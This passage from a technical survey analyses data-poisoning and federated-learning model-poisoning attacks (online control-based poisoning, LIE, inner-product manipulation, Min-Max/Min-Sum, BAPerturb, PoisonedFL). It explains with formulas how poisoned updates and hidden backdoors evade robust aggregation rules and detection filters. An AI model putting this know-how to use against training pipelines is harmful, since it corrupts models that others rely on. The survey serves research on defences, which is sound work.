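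Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using the average of the classifiers from the second half of the stream so far, so that no small group of examples has too much influence, but they did not test this. Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance, so the results are best read as an estimate of what a very well-informed attacker could do.

### Poisoning as a control problem

A more realistic attacker sees the stream only as it arrives. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) treat this attacker's task as a stochastic optimal control problem, which means steering a system under uncertainty.

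- The state is the learner's current parameters θ_t together with the clean example z_t that has just arrived.
- The action is the altered example a_t that the attacker passes on in place of z_t.
- The learner then updates its parameters using a_t, and the environment draws the next clean example at random.
- The cost at each step is λ × (how far the model is from what the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker altered the example). The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the first part.

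The attacker wants a policy (a rule that picks an action for every state) that minimizes the expected total cost. In this total, a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ slightly below one. The attacker doesn't know the distribution of future data, so it estimates one from the examples seen so far. It then plans a sequence of actions against simulated data, carries out only the first, and plans again at the next step. Engineers call this model predictive control and use it widely in cars and chemical plants.

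Zhang and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem. A clustering algorithm watches a stream of numbers that come from two groups centred at −1 and +1. Its estimates of the two centres start at −2 and +2 and would normally move inwards to the true values. The attacker wants them to move outwards, to −3 and +3. These are the attacker's total costs after 500 steps:

| Attacker | Total cost | Saving compared with no attack |
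| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 3,643 | – |
| Greedy (minimises the current step's cost) | 3,372 | 7% |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 | 65% |
| Policy learned by reinforcement learning | 1,267 | 65% |
| Clairvoyant (knows all future data) | 1,256 | 66% |

The greedy attacker altered each example only slightly, because one step moves the model so little that the immediate benefit of a larger alteration never outweighed the penalty for making it. The planning attacker made large alterations early despite the penalty, which quickly drove the estimates to their targets. It then needed only small changes to hold them there.

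The same pattern appeared on ten real datasets, five with logistic regression and five with clustering. Greedy attacks did barely better than no attack on all ten. Planning 80 steps ahead matched the clairvoyant attacker on the seven datasets where Zhang and colleagues found it computationally feasible. On the other three they planned only 20 steps ahead, which did worse than the policy learned by reinforcement learning. In some cases this shorter-range planner behaved like a mixture of the greedy and far-sighted attackers. The planner also sacrificed a lot early on, and in several of the logistic regression runs its running cost was higher than that of doing nothing for about the first 50 steps.

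Not knowing the future data hardly hurt the attacker here, a stronger result than the theory guarantees. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss from using an estimated data distribution is at most γC_max ε/(1 − γ)², where C_max is the largest possible cost of one step and ε measures the error in the estimate. With their γ of 0.99, this bound is 9,900 × C_max × ε. Since the total cost can never exceed 100 × C_max, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01.

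Operators have reason to read the cost figures with some care, because the figures combine damage and effort in proportions that the attacker chooses. The experiments also allow the attacker to alter every example in the stream, and they include no defence. A filter for unusual examples might well catch the burst of large alterations at the start of the planned attack.

### How strong the attack has to be

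For linear learners, Margiotta and colleagues derive exactly how far such an attack eventually moves the model. As described earlier, when batches are very large, an attacker who gives false labels a weight *a* in the mix moves the model a fraction *a* of the way to the attacker's target. The remaining step is to find the *a* that the attacker would choose.

Let C be the price of altering labels, on a scale where C = 1 means that replacing the labels completely costs the attacker as much as leaving the model completely correct. If the model has moved a fraction *a* of the way, the cost of each step is proportional to

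C*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

The minimum is at *a* = 1/(1 + C). If the attacker's target is the correct model with its sign reversed, accuracy collapses once *a* exceeds one half, which happens when C drops even slightly below 1. Accuracy is unaffected when C is slightly above 1.

The learning rate does not appear in this result. It determines how quickly the model reaches its final position and how much it fluctuates there. The number of steps needed to reach that position is inversely proportional to the rate, so lowering the rate gives an operator more time to notice the attack but doesn't reduce the eventual damage.

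Perhaps surprisingly, larger batches keep the average model farther from the attacker's target. With P examples per batch and a greedy attacker, the average model settles at a fraction 1/(1 + CP/(P + 2)) of the way to the target. The next table shows this fraction for C = 1. Its last column gives the value of C below which the average model ends up nearer to the target than to the correct model.

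| Examples per batch | Average weight of the false label | Distance moved towards the target | Critical C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

When the model trains on single examples, the attacker alters labels half as much as with huge batches but moves the model 50% further. This is because some inputs affect the model much more than others, and the attacker saves its large alterations for those. When the attacker has to use one mixture for a whole batch, the inputs' effects average out and it loses this advantage. Larger batches are not a dependable defence, though, because if the attacker can alter each label in the batch separately, the model settles at 1/(1 + C/3) whatever the batch size, the same as for single examples.

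The attacker may also control only a fraction ρ of each batch. For large batches, the model then moves 1/(1 + C/ρ) of the way to the attacker's target, so with ρ = 10% and C = 1 it moves 9%. To move it halfway, the attacker would need C = 0.1. It would also need to supply labels beyond its target, because the distance moved equals ρ*a*, and reaching one half with ρ = 0.1 takes *a* = 5. If the learner rejected such labels, keeping *a* at or below 1, this attacker could move the model at most a tenth of the way, a limit set by its share of the data, as with the anomaly detector.

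The abrupt fall in accuracy occurs in neural networks as well as in linear models and the logistic regression mentioned earlier. Margiotta and colleagues found it in a small convolutional network trained on handwritten 1s and 7s, and in two larger image networks in which only the last layer was retrained to tell cats from dogs.

In Margiotta and colleagues' linear model, the greedy attack did almost as well as the clairvoyant one and altered the labels in nearly the same way. This only appears to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' comparison, because the two papers use "greedy" differently. Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacker looks one step ahead but multiplies the damage at that step by a weight tuned beforehand on past data. The best weight is roughly the number of steps for which a change keeps affecting the model, which is 50 in their main simulations. Most of the benefit of planning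 in these simple systems may therefore come from accounting for lasting damage, which an attacker can do with a single well-chosen weight, without simulating the future.

### When learning still converges

The results so far concern an attacker who never stops. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study which patterns of attack a learner can withstand in the long run. In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, and loses access to each one before the next arrives. They consider learners that fit the current task with a penalty for moving away from the previous model, and that can choose the penalty for each task.

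They classify attacks by frequency, size and direction. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, T, and infrequent if it stays fixed as T grows. An attack is unbounded if the permitted size M of each attack (measured as an average squared change) grows at least in proportion to T. It is shifted if the changes have a non-zero average, which pushes the model in some direction, and non-shifted if they are noise with an average of zero. They examine whether the model's error, beyond what is unavoidable, falls to zero as T grows.

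| Frequency | Size | Shifted? | Does learning converge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with their detection method |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes |

The proof of the negative results needs only one parameter. Let e_t be the model's error after task t. Each task mixes the old error with whatever is wrong in the new data:

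e_t = c_t e_(t−1) + (1 − c_t)(noise + attack),

where the learner picks c_t between 0 and 1 through its penalty. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every task. To get rid of its initial error, the learner must choose the c_t so that their product tends to zero. But then the average error tends to Δ. If it learns from the data at all, it learns the shift as well, and nothing in the data distinguishes the shift from the truth.

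The effect of zero-mean attacks depends on their size. The final error is a weighted sum of the attacks, with weights that add up to almost one. The learner does best by spreading the weights evenly over the T tasks, which leaves an average squared error of M/T from the attack. This error vanishes if M is bounded but not if M grows as fast as T. With Δ = 0.2, a constant shift leaves a permanent error of 0.2, while zero-mean attacks of the same size leave an error of about 0.006 after 1,000 tasks. Constant pushes and random signs differed in the same way in the previous section, but Hu and Duan's result is stronger because it holds for every penalty the learner might choose.

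Even without a guarantee, a small shift does little permanent harm, because the permanent error in the proof is exactly as large as the shift. Margiotta and colleagues' threshold suggests that a classifier may not lose any accuracy from a small shift. The proof also assumes that the learner has no trusted data to compare with.

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose a detection score computed from the last two updates. A large update could come from a poisoned task or from an honest task correcting earlier poison. The score removes this ambiguity by canceling the influence of everything before the last two tasks, and the learner discards both tasks when the score is unusually high. For linear regression with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan prove that the remaining squared error is of order K²/T after K poisoned tasks, if the honest data is informative enough. An undetected attack can be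 quite large because the detection threshold grows as √T, but the learner gives each task a weight of only about 1/T, so K such attacks together contribute an error of about K/√T.

They tested the method on two standard image collections split into 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned, and it caught every attack on both. On the first collection, accuracy alone did not clearly reveal the attacks, but the score jumped at each one. However, ten attacks in 100 tasks stretches the meaning of "infrequent". An attacker who kept up that rate indefinitely would count as frequent in the theory, and the guarantee would not apply if the attacker's shifts were small enough to stay under the threshold.

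The iCaRL method, which stores clean examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into training, withstood the shifted attacks better than a standard penalty method but less well than the detection score. Under frequent zero-mean attacks, it did much worse than the penalty methods. Hu and Duan attribute this to iCaRL's lack of a penalty, which leaves the model more sensitive to carefully aimed noise.

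### Planning against federated learning

Zhang and colleagues' formulation carries over to federated learning with few changes. The state is the global model, the action is the set of malicious updates for the round, and the attacker's reward is the resulting rise in loss. The problem is harder, though, because the attacker cannot see the honest clients' data, which it needs to predict how they will respond, and because the state consists of perhaps millions of numbers. Margiotta and colleagues had trouble with the size of the state even in a small two-layer network, where their reinforcement-learning attacker could observe only the last layer's weights. They consider the approach impractical for large models.

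In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (2022), Li, Sun and Zheng describe an attacker that estimates what the clients' data looks like from the sequence of global models. The attacker uses that estimate to simulate the federated system, then trains an attack policy in the simulation before using it on the real system. They report that this attack does more damage than the existing attacks they compared it with, including when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. Later work extended the approach to backdoors.

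Such a policy looks ahead and is also trained against the server's particular aggregation rule. These are two separate advantages over an attack that optimises each round separately, and they are easy to confuse. A fair test of planning would give the round-by-round attack the same training and a tuned weight on lasting damage, like the one that brought Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attack so close to the clairvoyant one.

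## Hiding each update within the normal variation of honest ones

In federated learning, a server can compare the clients' updates before using them. Honest updates differ because each client trains on different data, and an attacker can hide a malicious update within this variation. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) proposed the best-known attack of this kind, which later papers call LIE. It shifts every parameter away from the honest average by a small amount that honest clients often exceed.

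### Choosing the size of the shift

For each parameter j, the attacker estimates the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of the values that honest clients propose. It can do this by running the normal training on the malicious clients' own data. Every malicious client then sends the same update, which has the value

μ_j + zσ_j

for parameter j. The number z is the same for all parameters.

Baruch and colleagues choose z so that the median lands on the malicious value. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious. A majority is 51, so the attacker needs 31 honest clients whose values lie even further out than its own. These make up 38.75% of the 80 honest clients. In a normal distribution, 38.75% of values lie more than 0.29 standard deviations above the mean, so z = 0.29. Sorted from the top, the values are then 31 honest ones, the 20 malicious copies and 49 honest ones, and the median falls among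 the copies. With n clients, m of them malicious, the general rule is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m and Φ(z) = (n − m − s)/(n − m),

where s is the number of honest clients needed and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z.

The NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) quote this formula. The preprint used (n − s)/n instead, which gives z = 0.50 in the same example. That is too large, because on average only about 25 of the 80 honest values lie beyond 0.50 standard deviations, and the attacker needs 31. For the preprint's own example, with 24 malicious clients among 50, its formula gives z = 1.75 and the later formula gives 1.43. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) used about 1.5 for that case.

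The attacker gains nothing by hiding against the median alone, because the median would move by only about 0.29 standard deviations even if the 20 malicious clients sent enormous values. The small shift helps because the same update also gets past rules that measure distance.

### Why distance tests miss it

The squared distance between two updates is the sum of their squared differences over all parameters. Suppose the model has d parameters, and honest values vary independently with standard deviation σ in each. An honest update lies about σ√d from the mean. An update shifted from the mean by 0.2σ in every parameter lies 0.2σ√d away, a fifth as far. For a model with a million parameters, the distances are 1,000σ and 200σ.

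About 16% of honest updates would lie within 0.2σ of the mean if the model had a single parameter. With a million parameters, practically none would, because an honest update would have to be unusually close to the average in most of its parameters at once.

This helps the attacker against Krum, which picks the update with the lowest score. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, each update's score sums its squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. Two honest updates have a squared distance of about 2dσ², since both contain noise. A malicious update has no noise of its own, so its squared distance from an honest one is only 1.04dσ², and its distance from the other malicious copies is zero. An honest update therefore scores about 137dσ² and a malicious one about 61dσ², so Krum picks a malicious update.

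Real updates are less tidy, but an attacker still has more room to hide when the model has more parameters and clients' data differ more, as Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*. A server could also look for updates that are suspiciously close to the mean or identical to one another, but Krum favors updates with exactly these properties.

### How the shift adds up

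In the earlier example of 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, the malicious clients make up a fifth of a plain average, so a shift of 0.2σ biases it by 0.2 × 0.2σ = 0.04σ in any one round. The honest clients contribute independent noise with a typical size of √80 × σ/100, or about 0.09σ, which is more than twice the bias.

Along a flat direction, where honest training undoes neither the bias nor the noise, the bias adds up to 0.04σT over T rounds. The noise partly cancels and grows only to about 0.09σ√T, so the two are equal after about five rounds.

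| Rounds | Summed bias | Typical summed noise | Bias ÷ noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04σ | 0.09σ | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2σ | 0.2σ | 1 |
| 25 | 1σ | 0.45σ | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4σ | 0.89σ | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 40σ | 2.8σ | 14 |

The model's movement equals these sums multiplied by the server's step size. Where the loss has curvature, the accumulated bias and noise both level off, but the bias remains larger. In the earlier one-parameter model, with curvature 1 and a step size of 0.01, the bias settles at an offset of 0.04σ and the noise at about 0.006σ.

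To accumulate, the shift must keep the same direction from round to round. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) explain that aggregation rules that ignore past rounds fail because these small hidden perturbations build up, and they propose worker momentum as the remedy.

A robust aggregation rule can speed up the accumulation. When Krum selects a malicious update, the model shifts by the full 0.2σ in that round, five times as much as under plain averaging.

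### The original experiments

Baruch and colleagues first measured how much damage a persistent shift does when there are no unshifted updates to offset it. They trained small networks with 51 clients and shifted every client's parameters in every round. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% with a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, and to 20.9% with a shift of 1. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell less, from 96.1% to 82.4% with a shift of 1.

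They then made only 20% of the clients malicious, with a shift of 1 on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging lost 28% of its accuracy, the trimmed mean 45% and Krum 66%. Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select candidates and then takes their trimmed mean, lost 52%. These must be relative losses, because the model started at 59.6%, so Krum ended at about 20%. That is close to the accuracy when every client was shifted, as one would expect if Krum selected a malicious update nearly every time. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift, although it has no protection against cruder attacks.

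These shifts were larger than the theory allows. With 12 malicious clients among 51, the later formula gives z = 0.36 and the preprint's gives 0.60, but the experiments used 1 and 1.5. Baruch and colleagues argue that Bulyan permits larger shifts because malicious updates can make up almost half of the candidates that reach its second stage, but that argument does not apply when the trimmed mean is used alone.

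They also hid backdoors within the band of normal variation. The attacker trained a model to respond to a bright square in the corner of an image, and kept each parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 80.7% of triggered images under the trimmed mean and 95.1% under Krum, but on only 7.3% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images was 55.6% under the trimmed mean, 52.5% under Krum and 59.1% under plain averaging. The backdoor could still be effective with such small shifts because the attacker could choose a different value within the band for each parameter.

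The NeurIPS reviewers liked the idea but criticised the evidence. One considered three models on small datasets far too few, and another asked whether the 12 malicious clients in the experiments knew the honest clients' data. The strength of the attack also varies in later work, so results for "LIE" in different papers may describe shifts of quite different sizes. *FedSECA* (2024), for example, found the z computed from client numbers ineffective with few participating organisations and used a hand-picked value slightly above 1.

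### Pushing against the gradient

Inner-product manipulation, the attack in *Fall of Empires*, hides in the same variation but uses a different direction. If g is the mean of the honest gradients, every malicious client sends −εg, for some positive number ε. The name refers to the inner product between the true gradient and the server's combined gradient. A small training step lowers the loss when this product is positive and raises it when the product is negative. Near the end of training, the true gradient is close to zero, so a robust rule can guarantee an output close to it and still produce a negative inner product.

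For the median, *Fall of Empires* proves that this can happen whenever the true gradient is small enough relative to the noise. With 12 malicious clients among 25, the gradient is small enough if every component is smaller than σ/√12, or about 0.29σ. Honest training shrinks the gradient but not the noise, so a successful run eventually meets this condition.

The best ε depends on the aggregation rule. A large ε works against the median because the median is affected only by which side of the honest values the malicious ones fall on. Krum rejects malicious values produced with a large ε but can select those produced with a small one. For example, suppose six honest clients propose 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients propose −0.1. Krum selects the value with the lowest score. The malicious value scores 0.0244 and the best honest value scores 0.0304, so Krum selects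 −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

The damage compounds when the server repeatedly selects the malicious update. In the one-parameter model, the honest gradient is μx, so selecting −εμx every round multiplies the offset x by 1 + βεμ each time. With β = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and μ = 1, the offset grows by 0.1% per round, or 2.7-fold over 1,000 rounds. It cannot grow without limit, because the honest gradient grows too, and −εg eventually lies too far from the honest updates for Krum to select it. Under plain averaging with 20% malicious clients, the same attack only shrinks each step by 22%, and reversing the direction would require ε above 4.

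The CIFAR-10 experiments agreed with this account. Training with the median failed for every positive ε tested, and made no progress even when the malicious clients sent zeros. Training with Krum failed for ε up to 1 but withstood an ε of 10. The attacker could see every honest gradient and controlled 12 of 25 clients in the median experiments and 11 of 25 in the Krum experiments. The results are therefore better evidence that the rules can fail near their limits than of how often they would fail in practice.

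### Limits based on the distances between honest updates

Both attacks send the honest mean plus some multiple of a chosen direction, a common form that *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) makes explicit. For LIE, the direction follows the standard deviations. For inner-product manipulation, it is the reverse of the mean. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), keep this form but search in each round for the largest multiple that meets a distance limit. They propose two limits:

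- **Min-Max:** the malicious update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- **Min-Sum:** the sum of its squared distances to all honest updates may be no larger than the largest such sum for an honest update.

Min-Max and Min-Sum both allow much larger shifts than LIE's formula. In the idealised model above, two honest updates have a squared distance of 2dσ², and an update shifted by zσ has a squared distance of (1 + z²)dσ² from an honest one. Min-Max therefore allows z up to about 1, and Min-Sum allows almost as much, compared with 0.29 under LIE. Real clients' updates differ in how far they lie from the mean, and a single pair of distant honest updates can relax the Min-Max limit. Min-Sum is usually stricter.

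Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The attacker saw only its own clients' data and didn't know the aggregation rule. The last three columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | LIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 53.5% | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
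| Bulyan | 66.9% | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

Giving the attacker every honest update changed most of these figures by only a few points. *PoCQ* (2026) tests LIE and Min-Max with full access to honest updates but notes that its own protocol would withhold them from a real attacker. Because full access usually made little difference here, withholding the updates may help less than hoped, at least when the malicious clients hold data similar to everyone else's.

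LIE can even improve a model. On a dataset of shopping records, it raised Krum's accuracy by 17.7 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to the regularising effect of small amounts of noise. Another likely reason is that the malicious update is close to an average over several clients, which is a better update than the single honest one Krum would otherwise select.

The attacks were much weaker when the server drew only ten of the 50 clients per round. Min-Max then lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 6.5 points instead of 38.7, and LIE lowered it by 4.9 instead of 19.4. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that many rounds then include very few malicious clients. Their measure, best accuracy, may exaggerate the difference because a few lucky rounds can raise it.

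These attacks remain standard tests, and *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) treats all four as current threats. Their ranking is less settled. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, repeated the comparison with 20% malicious clients and describe LIE as ineffective in most cases against a defended server. But their CIFAR-10 figures show that LIE reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy by 38.6 percentage points, compared with 16.0 for Min-Max and 17.2 for Min-Sum. This reverses the earlier order. With FLTrust, all three attacks reduced accuracy by less than 9 points. Mouri and colleagues also doubt that an attacker could coordinate so many devices in a large system.

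### Fitting the update to the server's filter

BAPerturb, a more recent attack, uses the previous round's global update as its reference point. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (AAAI 2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues describe every defence as a boundary around the updates it trusts. Some defences exclude updates outside the boundary, while others only give them less weight. The attack searches for updates that the server will still trust and then alters them.

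For defences that exclude updates, it imposes two constraints on the malicious update. The cosine similarity between the malicious update and the last global update, which measures how closely their directions agree, must stay above a floor. The distance between the two must also be at least M, so that the malicious update has some effect. Min-Max and Min-Sum instead set a maximum distance to keep the update hidden.

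Among updates that satisfy both constraints, the attack selects for the closest match in direction and the smallest distance. Taken literally, this rule would produce a rescaled copy of the last global update, which would mainly change the speed of training. Most of the harm presumably comes from the next step, which reverses the signs of some of the update's values. The experiments do not test the two steps separately.

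Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10, with 10% taking part in each of 2,000 rounds, and compared 13 aggregation rules and defences. These are some of the resulting error rates, where 90% is equivalent to guessing:

| Rule | LIE | Min-Max | BAPerturb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean | 73.0% | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Median | 73.6% | 11.4% | 83.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 90.0% | 45.6% |
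| FLAME | 14.8% | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| RoseAgg | 39.0% | 32.2% | 19.9% |

BAPerturb reduced the model to guessing under seven of the 13 defenses, but older attacks did far more damage under Multi-Krum, and FLAME withstood all three attacks in the table. The gap was wider on handwritten digits, where BAPerturb produced an error rate of 68.9% under the trimmed mean, compared with under 5% for LIE and Min-Max. The implications for a real system are hard to judge because Zhao and colleagues say only that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients. The results would be alarming if 5% of clients were malicious, but much less so if 40% were.

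Zhao and colleagues describe the damage as accumulating over many rounds, but their constraints apply only to the current update and don't require malicious updates to push in the same direction from one round to the next. Using the last global update as a reference weakly links the rounds, because a push that has entered the global update can influence the next malicious one. But with a cosine floor of 0.5, for example, each update could turn by up to 60 degrees from the last global update. If the server adopted such updates in full, three turns could reverse the original direction.

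## Keeping malicious updates consistent from round to round

BAPerturb and the other attacks in the previous section choose each update for the current round alone. PoisonedFL instead chooses one direction for all its updates before the attack begins. Xie and colleagues, who presented it in 2025 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, argue that earlier attacks do poorly against robust rules because their updates cancel out from one round to the next.

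### How often attacks reverse their own pushes

The argument starts from a measurement of two older attacks. In each round, the Fang attack, from 2020, searches for the malicious updates that will move the combined update furthest from what it would otherwise have been. MPAF, which Cao and Gong proposed in 2022, needs much less information. The attacker picks a bad model w′, and every fake client sends the difference between w′ and the current global model, greatly scaled up. Fang and Gong also co-wrote PoisonedFL, so these comparisons presumably use the older attacks correctly.

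Xie and colleagues ran both attacks against the trimmed mean on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In each round they recorded the flipping rate, the share of parameters whose sign in the malicious update changed from the previous round. If one update raises a parameter and the next lowers it, the second undoes at least part of the first. Random signs would give a flipping rate of 50%.

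MPAF's rate stayed above 35% throughout. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, the Fang attack's rate was around 10% and the model's error was high. The rate then rose quickly and was above 40% for roughly the last 1,500 rounds, by which time the model had become accurate again.

A rough calculation suggests that sign flips could cancel most of a parameter's accumulated displacement. Suppose all pushes on a parameter have the same size and each has probability f of reversing the previous one's sign, independently of earlier rounds. After T rounds, the typical net displacement is about √(T(1 − f)/f) pushes. For T = 1,000, this is 39 pushes at a flipping rate of 40%, 43 at 35% and 95 at 10%, compared with 1,000 if the sign never changed. Real flips are probably not independent, since some parameters may flip in almost every round while others keep the same sign for long periods.

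The timing of the Fang attack's decline doesn't show that sign flipping caused it. The attack pushes the model in the opposite direction to honest updates. Early in training, honest updates tend to point the same way for many rounds, so the attack's signs are stable too. Near the end, honest updates are mostly noise, so the attack's signs flip often. The model's recovery may therefore have caused some of the flipping, even if flipping also helped the model recover.

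*FedGraM* (2025), a paper on defences, describes MPAF's fake clients as highly consistent, with a cumulative effect over many rounds. This is compatible with the high flipping rate measured for MPAF, because the clients push towards a fixed target, w′, and the direction of that push can change. If w′ never changes, the push on a parameter reverses exactly when the global model crosses that parameter's value in w′. A high flipping rate then means that many parameters are hovering around their targets and have little further to go. MPAF can still do a lot of damage this way. On CIFAR-10, it raised the error from 34.7% to 67.7% under the trimmed mean and from 35.0% to 90.0% under norm clipping.

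### Fixing the direction in advance

PoisonedFL avoids MPAF's problem by having no target to reach. Before the attack, the attacker draws a random sign vector s, with one entry of +1 or −1 for every parameter. Ideally, it would then choose all its updates for the whole of training to solve one problem:

maximise ‖g^1 + g^2 + … + g^T‖ subject to sign(g^1 + g^2 + … + g^T) = s.

As before, g^t is the combined update in round t, so the sum is the total change in the global model. The attacker wants this change to be as large as possible while raising every parameter marked +1 and lowering every parameter marked −1.

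The attacker picks a random direction because it has no data to find a more harmful one. A random move does little damage if it is short but can do a great deal if it is long (see the section on geometry). The choice of s appears to matter little. Xie and colleagues tried six different random vectors on CIFAR-10, and the final error ranged from 88.2% to 90.0% under FLTrust and from 80.7% to 86.6% under FLAME.

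Nobody could solve this problem in advance. The combined update in round 500 depends on what honest clients send in that round, which depends on the model they receive, which depends on the previous 499 rounds of attack. Xie and colleagues therefore replace it with a problem for each round:

maximise ‖g^t‖ subject to sign(g^t) = s.

This is a stricter requirement, because a sum can have the right signs even when some of its terms do not, but it ensures that the changes to each parameter add up without cancelling. The substitute also doesn't account for how a push in this round will change the honest updates in later ones, as the planning attackers described earlier did.

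An attacker who knows neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates cannot solve even the one-round problem. PoisonedFL instead gives every malicious update the signs s, which should tend to give the combined updates the same signs. In a test on shopping records, at least 99.8% of the signs in the model's total change matched s under five robust rules, and 94.9% matched under FLAME.

### Adjusting the size and checking the effect

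The attacker computes each malicious update by multiplying each parameter's fixed sign by a magnitude that changes every round. The fixed signs make the updates accumulate in the same direction, and the magnitudes help them get past the server's filter.

The attacker wants the magnitudes in its updates to resemble those of honest updates, which it cannot see. It roughly estimates the honest contribution by taking the global model's change in the last round and subtracting a rescaled version of what its own clients sent. It uses this estimate to decide which parameters should get large changes and which small ones, and it bases the overall length of its updates on the length of the last global change.

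The server doesn't tell clients whether it has rejected their updates, so the attacker has to infer this as well. It compares s with the signs of the global model's total change over recent rounds. If the server had filtered out every malicious update, each sign would match s with probability one half, however strongly the honest changes are correlated, because s is random and independent of them. If the number of matches exceeds a threshold that chance would exceed only 1% of the time, the attacker keeps the relative size of its updates the same. Otherwise it makes them smaller.

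With d parameters, the share of matches that arises by chance has a standard deviation of 0.5/√d. The 1% threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above one half, which gives the following values:

| Parameters in the model | Share of matching signs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 51.16% |
| 100,000 | 50.37% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.12% |
| 10,000,000 | 50.04% |

A large model thus makes the attacker's test very sensitive, and the server can't easily prevent the test because clients need the global model to train. But the test detects only a trace of the attack, so updates could pass it for thousands of rounds and still move the model too little to cause errors. It can also miss malicious updates that did affect the model, because honest clients repairing earlier damage move the parameters against s and so reduce the number of matches.

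### How much damage it did

Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, Purchase (the shopping records, in 100 classes) and FEMNIST (handwritten characters in 62 classes). They used the default set-up described earlier, adding 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones and drawing 144 clients per round. Training lasted 6,000 rounds on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The server used either plain averaging or one of eight defences, giving 45 combinations of dataset and method.

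The attack raised the error rate in all 45 cases, by between 15.84 and 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of them, the final model was close to random guessing or worse. The 90.67-point increase is not very informative because it came from plain averaging on Purchase, where fake clients sending huge random vectors did almost as well. The largest increase under a defence was 87.93 points, for norm clipping on MNIST. The smallest was for FLAME on Purchase, where the error rate rose from 12.3% without an attack to 28.1%.

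PoisonedFL did more damage than all seven rival attacks in 32 of the 40 combinations with a defence. In six others, both it and at least one rival reduced the model to guessing. Five of the rivals, including the Fang attack, LIE and Min-Max, had the large advantage of seeing every genuine client's update, and the Fang attack also knew the aggregation rule. When Xie and colleagues made some of these attacks work from data reconstructed from early global models, the attacks usually did worse. With reconstructed data, the Fang attack left the model's error on MNIST under the median defence at 4.7%, the same as with no attack, while PoisonedFL raised it to 86.5%.

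PoisonedFL also worked with fewer fake clients. On CIFAR-10, it defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME when the number of fake clients was 5% of the number of genuine ones. That is still far above the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for model poisoning. The lowest share that Xie and colleagues tested was 1%.

They attribute the attack's success to the length of the model's total change. Their own figures for Purchase under the trimmed mean show that length is only part of the explanation:

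| Attack | Length of the model's total change | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh random vectors | 25 | 9.9% |
| LIE | 27 | 8.8% |
| Min-Sum | 41 | 21.0% |
| Min-Max | 48 | 20.8% |
| Fang | 61 | 70.0% |
| MPAF | 14 | 35.1% |
| PoisonedFL | 657 | 53.9% |

PoisonedFL moved the model more than ten times as far as the Fang attack but did less damage. MPAF moved it the least and still quadrupled the error. The Fang attacker could see the honest updates and aim against them, which evidently made each unit of movement much more harmful. An attacker who can see only the global model is left with moving it a long way in a random direction.

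### Which parts of the attack matter

Xie and colleagues also tested simpler ways of setting the magnitudes on CIFAR-10. In one, the attacker changed every parameter by the same amount, without imitating honest updates. This was much weaker than their full attack against Multi-Krum and FLTrust, but about as strong against several other defences. In another, the attacker always sent enormous updates, which worked about as well as the full attack against the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping, but much less well against Multi-Krum and FLDetector.

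Multi-Krum rejects an extreme update entirely. Such an update still shifts the median and the trimmed mean towards the attacker's side, and norm clipping reduces its size without changing its direction. Against the last three rules, keeping the same direction in every round is therefore enough. Choosing magnitudes carefully matters mainly against rules that accept or reject each update as a whole.

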